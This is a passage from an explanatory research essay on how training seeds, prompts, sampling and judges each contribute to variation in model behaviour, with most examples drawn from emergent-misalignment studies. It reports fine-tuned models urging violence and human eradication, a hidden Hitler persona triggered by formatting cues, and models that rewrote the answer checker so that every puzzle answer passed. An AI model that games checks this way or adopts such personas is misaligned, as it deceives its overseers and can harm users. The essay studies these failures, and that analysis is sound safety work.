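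Juneja and colleagues followed 100 other BERT copies as they learned to recognise duplicate questions, to see whether longer training would bring the groups together. Copies near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted into the larger one, but copies near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre.

The two groups may not be fully distinct types. A clustering program set to find two groups will return two whether or not they are real. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis with RoBERTa, a model with the same design as BERT but longer initial training, the program again returned two groups even though the gaps showed no clear clusters. Even among the BERT copies, members of the larger group that were closer to the boundary behaved a little more like the smaller group.

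A barrier doesn't guarantee an important difference in behavior either. The duplicate-question copies formed clear groups, but the groups averaged 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on a test with rearranged words. They differed more clearly on ordinary questions, relative to the spread within each group. Juneja and colleagues accept that the test may not capture what distinguishes the groups. They also found curved paths of nearly constant loss between BERT copies in different groups, so the barrier separates those copies only along a straight path.

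The method would be hard to apply to the public maze agents. Earlier work found barriers between image classifiers trained from scratch, even when they started with the same random weights, so a barrier could also separate two maze agents that have the same preferences. A researcher could avoid this problem by training one maze agent, then fine-tuning 100 copies of it with different seeds.

### Networks that do or don't learn to add

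Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on simple arithmetic. For each network size, they used 200 seeds for addition and 250 for counting. The addition examples had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. In the counting task, the network had to list every number between two given numbers, with up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.

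The smallest networks all failed on the longer addition problems. At many larger sizes, the networks split into one group that solved most problems and another that solved few. The share that succeeded rose fairly gradually with size, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success once successes outnumbered failures. A researcher with only one network of each size could easily mistake that jump for a sudden gain in ability.

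In counting, wider networks had lower average accuracy over part of the range because fewer of them scored at least 50%. Among those that did, accuracy kept rising with width. A reader who saw only the average over seeds could wrongly conclude that width made every network worse at counting.

One objection is that the scoring creates the two groups, because an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose a network gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right independently, with the same probability. It would get almost no whole answers right at 80% accuracy per digit, less than 4% at 92%, and 96% at 99.9%. Networks with a wide range of per-digit accuracy would therefore look like a single group that fails completely.

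Zhao and colleagues responded with a score that has no cutoff. For each digit or symbol of the correct answer, they calculated the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that symbol. They then took the largest loss in each answer and averaged these losses over all the test problems. A slight change in a network's probabilities changes this score only slightly. Using the largest loss keeps the score close to the original measure, since one wrong digit makes an answer wrong and an average over all the digits could hide it.

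The addition networks still formed two groups on this score. In counting, the failures were more spread out. In one case where about a quarter of the networks failed, the failures formed a wide, low hump rather than a sharp peak.

This is a good answer to the claim that a pass/fail cutoff produced the groups. But it doesn't rule out an underlying continuum, because a smooth formula can also create peaks, as it did when log-odds became proxy rates. As an extreme example, suppose that the log-odds *x* a network gives to the right answer on a single yes-or-no question follow one bell curve across networks, with mean −4.5 and standard deviation 3. The distribution of the loss, ln(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), then has two equally high peaks, at about 0.01 and 4.4, with a valley about two thirds as high between them.

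### Eighty versions of a larger model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be extremely expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixes of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mix.

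With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, nearly all the models scored close to 0%. With 10%, they split into one group near 0% and another at or above 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around or above the guessing level. At the 10% mix, the distribution of loss across models also had more than one peak, and a dip test gave a p-value below 0.001. Loss is continuous, so the exact ties that cause problems for dip tests on small counts are unlikely here. The distribution of the models' loss on the training text had a single smooth peak.

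This is strong evidence that the 80 results don't come from a distribution with one peak. But the two groups differ mostly in whether a model answers in the required format, since a model can score 25% without knowing anything about the subject. In maze terms, this is closer to a difference in competence than in preference. Measuring loss also revealed clusters among low-scoring models that accuracy had hidden, so the apparent number of types depends partly on the measure.

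At the same 10% mix, a version of Qwen2.5 three times as large always scored around or above the guessing level. The paper reports 80 models per mix for this version too in its main text, but 20 in an appendix. Eighty models without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about 4%, but with 20 models the rate could be as high as 14%.

All the models also started with mostly the same weights from the original training. The experiment shows that random final layers and later training can be enough to produce two groups, but it can't show how often those groups would appear if someone repeated the whole process, including the original training.

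### More layers, more consistent networks

Of the studies by Zhao and colleagues, the one that uses the unicorn sentences is closest to a choice between goals. They trained transformers from scratch, with 80 seeds for each setting, and tested them on sentences where the two grammatical rules produce different questions. A network that always follows the correct rule scores 100%, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%.

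The scores of the three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%, and only a few networks reached 100%. With six layers and the same training data, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The three-layer networks resemble population A, in which every agent sometimes pursues one goal and sometimes the other, while the six-layer networks come close to fitting the pure account, in which each agent keeps one goal. The same task can therefore produce either split, depending on the size of the network. Zhao and colleagues think the smaller networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule properly.

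The question examples in training always fit both rules. The networks also learned to copy statements, and the researchers varied the share of these whose structure favours the correct rule. Raising that share to 10% increased average accuracy from near 0% to about 80%. Some networks still stayed near 0%, and some did so even when all the copied statements favoured the correct rule. If goals behave the same way, a training change could greatly lower the pooled rate and still leave some agents fully committed to the proxy.

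A network that scores 0% doesn't necessarily follow the wrong rule, because it could be producing some other incorrect question. The share of answers that match each rule, and the share that match neither, would show which it does, much like the three counts in a maze test.

### Two groups from five runs

Two types of claim are much weaker when they rest on a handful of seeds. *Below the Noise Floor* (Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque, August 2026) compared ways of training a small language model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. For each healthcare request, the small model had to choose the right software function from two to four candidates. The researchers ran eight training methods with three to six seeds each and tested every model on 111 requests.

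Three of the methods showed "bimodal collapse", meaning that at least one seed scored below 55% while others trained normally. The five seeds of the method with the most collapses scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%.

These scores don't clearly fall into two groups. Sumit and colleagues place the upper three close to the ordinary training method, which averaged 82.6%, but one of the three scored 62.2%, about 20 points lower. The two collapsed runs are 17 points apart, and the better of them is closer to the 62.2% run than to the other collapsed run. A cutoff of 65% instead of 55% would have counted three runs as collapsed instead of two. The scores show that this method is unreliable, but a broad continuum of outcomes would explain them as well as two groups would.

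The same caution applies to the methods that never collapsed. Sumit and colleagues describe two of them as stable across all observed seeds, based on four seeds each. A method that collapses in 40% of runs would still produce four good runs in a row 13% of the time. Each run took 35 to 50 minutes on one graphics card, so training 80 models with the most erratic method would take 47 to 67 hours and match the sample sizes of Zhao and colleagues.

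A single run can still show that a type of failure exists if the researchers read what the model wrote. One model scored 0.9%, far below what guessing would give. In 107 of its 110 wrong answers, it wrote out its reasoning and then stopped before naming a function. The other collapsed models named the wrong function instead. That method was run with only three seeds, so this failure could occur in anywhere from about 1% to 90% of runs.

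## How does the question apply to language models that sample their answers?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The program running the model usually samples each token from the model's probabilities, as it can with a maze agent's actions. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, unlike BERT and the image classifiers.

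The question matters for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes some of a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code that nobody had asked for. The model went on to suggest violence as a way to make quick cash and to advocate human eradication, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

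*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the original rate of misaligned answers as 20%, so most of the model's answers were still harmless. That rate could mean that one fine-tuned copy in five is always misaligned, that every copy gives a misaligned answer one time in five, or that every copy always gives misaligned answers to one question in five.

### Four sources of variation

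Each fine-tuned copy corresponds to an agent in the maze experiments, and each prompt to a level. Language model experiments also need a judge to decide whether each answer is misaligned, whereas a maze log records which object the agent reached. The judge is usually another language model, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. Most studies count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30.

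Two verdicts can therefore differ because of the copy, the prompt, the sampled tokens or the judge. A nested design separates these sources:

1. Fine-tune several copies on the same data, changing only the training seed.
2. Give every copy the same prompts.
3. Sample many answers from each copy to each prompt, starting a new conversation each time.
4. Have the judge score some of the answers twice.

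Starting a new conversation for each answer keeps the answers independent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that played a series of games and remembered the earlier ones. Once a model had cheated in one game, it almost always cheated again, so twenty games in one conversation give much less evidence about the model than twenty separate conversations.

As in the mazes, half the fraction of pairs that disagree gives the variance that remains when whatever the two results have in common is held fixed. The table shows an invented example with a pooled rate of 20%.

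| What the two verdicts have in common | Pairs that disagree | Half of that |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer, judged twice | 4% | 0.02 |
| The same copy and prompt | 16% | 0.08 |
| The same copy, different prompts | 28% | 0.14 |
| The same prompt, different copies | 22% | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 32% | 0.16 |

The total variance is 0.16. The judge contributes 0.02, and sampling contributes 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. General differences between copies contribute 0.16 − 0.14 = 0.02, and general differences between prompts contribute 0.16 − 0.11 = 0.05. The remaining 0.01 comes from differences between copies that appear only on particular prompts. The intraclass correlation for copies is 0.02/0.16 = 0.125, so retraining matters, but less than the choice of prompt or sampling.

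When a design leaves out a level, the variance from that level is included in the estimate for another. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in output on creative writing tasks to sampling within one model. A tester who collected only one answer per prompt would mistake this variance for an effect of the prompt or the model.

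Domingues and colleagues cover three of the four levels. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, sampled ten answers to each free-form prompt from a pool of 3,202 test items, and used two judges. But they trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed, so their results can't show how much another run would differ.

For most of the misaligned models, they also trained a harmless control with the same seed, and they conclude that training randomness can't explain a difference between the two. That conclusion is too strong, because Jordan's classifiers differed almost as much after a tiny change to one weight as after a change of seed, and new training data changes far more than one weight. The controls showed almost no misalignment, though, so the main result probably doesn't depend on this argument.

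### Which seed?

Papers on language models use the word "seed" for several things. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), ten seeds are ten samples from one model. In some automated safety tests, a seed is a starting scenario that another model develops into a conversation. Comparing results across either kind of seed doesn't measure the effect of retraining.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports how the scores of models that solve competition mathematics problems vary across both sampling seeds and training seeds. When the model was fixed and only the sampling seed changed, scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. Scores from three separate training runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Those scores also include sampling noise, so the runs may hardly have differed.

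A spread across training seeds can come entirely from the scoring. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), one language model described a medical image classifier's findings and another judged the description. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 across training seeds. When the researchers kept one classifier fixed and repeated only the writing and judging 20 times, the standard deviation was 0.09.

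Comparing models trained on different datasets doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The copies gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, over 168 prompts with eight answers each. The financial copy's higher rate could come from its data or from chance in that training run. The rates differed more between prompt sets than between copies, rising to 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7% on another set of nine prompts.

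### Copies that differ only in their training seed

Zhao and colleagues' 80 retrained Qwen models split into two groups on a multiple-choice exam. The evidence on sampled answers comes from far fewer copies, but some of them differ too much for sampling to plausibly explain it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model all learned to reason in Greek every time, but the share of answers that omitted the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across the runs. The same retraining can therefore affect one behavior consistently and another unpredictably.

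In the clearest case, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 questions with answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Earlier work had shown that this can make a model claim to be Hitler when a prompt uses the same unusual formatting as those questions. To prevent this, they tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that explains the odd behavior, in the hope that the model won't show it without the instruction. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

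They trained ten copies with different seeds and asked each one its name 1,000 times per instruction, using the unusual formatting. Without an added instruction, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the training instruction, the rate was close to 100%. But with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be Hitler, while others did in up to 90% of answers.

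Few other explanations fit this comparison. All the copies answered the same question, and the researchers searched the answers for the name "Hitler", so neither the prompt nor a judge could have caused the difference. Sampling would change a rate based on 1,000 answers by only one or two percentage points. If half of the copies had a rate of 0% and half had a rate of 90%, the intraclass correlation would be 0.82, slightly higher than in population B.

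The copies differed most on an instruction that was similar to the training instruction but not identical. On the exact training instruction, nearly all of them behaved alike, so a tester who used only that one would have concluded that retraining makes no difference. The choice of test also mattered in the maze experiments, where the results depended on whether the line was red or green.

Dubiński and colleagues left one of the ten copies out of their main analysis because inoculation had failed to suppress the persona. Leaving it out is reasonable for studying what triggers a persona that inoculation has hidden, but the failure matters a lot to a developer. One failure in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.3% and 45%.

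All of these copies also started from the same pretrained model, so the comparisons capture only the randomness in the last stage of training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) repeated both stages, with 43 pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in how well the networks generalized after fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment with seven pretraining seeds, most gave consistently good or consistently bad results, and the fine-tuning seed decided the outcome only for those near the boundary between the two. If harmful behavior follows the same pattern, fine-tuning one model many times would greatly understate how much that behavior could change if the model were retrained from scratch.

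None of these studies separates all four sources of variation in misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues come closest. They generally use three to ten copies, eight questions and 100 answers to each question, but they use the repeats mainly to put error bars on averages. Separating the sources fully would also require each copy's rate of misaligned answers on every question and a second judgment of some of the answers.

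### Rules that look like chance

Dubiński and colleagues mainly studied conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt contains a cue related to the training data. In one experiment, they trained copies on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. These copies answered normal questions almost perfectly, but often gave harmful answers when told to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the average rates in four experiments. In each experiment, every copy answered eight questions 100 times each.

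| Model and training | Copies | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | 3 | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | 3 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | 3 | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | 7 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue in the last row was a note saying the answer was for a class. It had much less effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time after the same training.

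A tester who pools prompts with and without the cue can mistake such a rule for chance. If the tester asks one of the persona copies its name 1,000 times and includes the training instruction in half of the prompts, the copy will claim to be Hitler about 500 times, which looks random. The tester can detect the rule by repeating each prompt, as with the maze levels, because two answers to the same prompt would almost always agree.

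Repeating a prompt reveals less when the cue only makes a harmful answer more likely. For GPT-4o with 20% insecure code, an even mix of prompts with and without the cue gives a pooled rate of about 11%. If the copy had an 11% chance of a harmful answer to every prompt, two answers to the same prompt would disagree 20% of the time. With rates of 22.3% with the cue and nearly zero without it, they would disagree 17% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 20%. Comparing the rates with and without the cue shows the rule immediately, but the tester has to think of the cue first.

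The 22.3% is an average over eight questions. The average rose steadily as Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, they trained six copies at each of three shares, and the 95% intervals for the peak and the trough didn't overlap.

Harmless training data can also produce a narrow failure that a general test misses. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned models on appropriate advice about selecting animals by sex. One of the models then gave misaligned answers to 34.4% of questions about gender equality between people, but none of its 400 sampled answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned.

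### Errors by the judge

A judge makes two kinds of error, so the Rogan-Gladen correction from the maze experiments applies here too. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), people checked a judge's verdicts on 320 answers. The judge caught 85.1% of the misaligned answers and correctly passed 98.9% of the others. In one group of 80 answers, it marked 27.5% as misaligned. The corrected rate is

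(0.275 + 0.989 − 1)/(0.851 + 0.989 − 1) = 0.264/0.840 = 31.4%,

almost exactly the 31.3% that people found. But in another group both the judge and the people found 26.3%, and the correction would wrongly raise this to 30.0%. The judge's error rates may differ from one kind of answer to another, although with groups this small the discrepancy amounts to only three answers.

False alarms matter most when misalignment is rare. A judge that wrongly flags 1.1% of good answers would give a perfectly aligned model a misalignment rate of 1.1%, more than the 0.41% in the table above. Dubiński and colleagues' judge must have had a lower false alarm rate on their questions, because it flagged no answers from the original GPT-4o as misaligned.

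The cutoff also adds noise. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a judge used only ten different alignment scores for 2,100 answers, all of them multiples of five. With a cutoff of 30, an answer that scores 25 counts as misaligned and one that scores 30 does not, so the misalignment rate depends heavily on how often the judge gives a single score. The researchers switched to the average score, which was more reliable. The choice of cutoff matters less for determining whether misalignment went up or down. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested cutoffs from 20 to 40 on 509,453 scored answers, and the direction of change was consistent in over 96% of comparisons at every cutoff.

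If a judge is generally harsh or lenient, having it score more answers doesn't correct that bias. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that such differences between judges were large for every model it tested. They mostly cancel out when comparing copies scored by the same judge, so they are a bigger problem for estimating the pooled rate than for showing that copies differ.

### What temperature zero settles

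The temperature is a setting that controls how random the sampling is. If the model gives token *i* a score of *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* its probability is

*p*ᵢ = *e*^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ *e*^(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A lower temperature magnifies the differences between scores. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, like a maze agent that always takes its most probable action. The table shows how temperature affects three tendencies when a single choice between two tokens decides the answer.

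| Temperature | A 55% tendency | A 45% tendency | A 20% tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 43% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | about 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature zero, two nearly indifferent copies can look like complete opposites, as in the mazes. A copy that has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer to each question when sampled normally would also look perfectly safe at temperature zero.

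In longer answers, temperature zero can make a model always show its less common behavior. Suppose 40% of a model's sampled answers are harmful and all begin with the same word, while the harmless 60% are divided equally among three other first words. The first word of the harmful answers is then the most probable, at 40% against 20% for each of the others, so at temperature zero the model always gives a harmful answer.

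*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested two models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles. One changed the program that checks its answers so that every answer passed. It cheated 85.0% of the time at temperature 1 and 96.3% of the time when it always took the most probable token. The other changed the puzzle's target number, and temperature made little difference to how often it cheated.

Temperature zero is still useful for showing that copies differ. If two copies had identical probabilities, they would give identical answers, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding in the hardware. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five copies that differed only in their training seed, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. At 0, any spread between the copies' harmfulness scores came from the seed, while at 0.7 sampling added to it. In the most extreme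 case, the score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. But a spread at temperature zero doesn't show how large the differences would be in normal use. Measuring that requires repeated samples at the temperature users will have.

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can compare copies without sampling answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models with different seeds and measured how far apart their probabilities for the next token were. The models first became more alike, then diverged. Larger models grew more alike again later in training, but smaller ones never did. Like the log-odds at a fork in the maze, this measure can reveal a difference between two copies that would take thousands of sampled answers to detect. But it averages over all tokens, so two copies could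 be very close on this measure and still differ on the few words that decide whether an answer is harmful.
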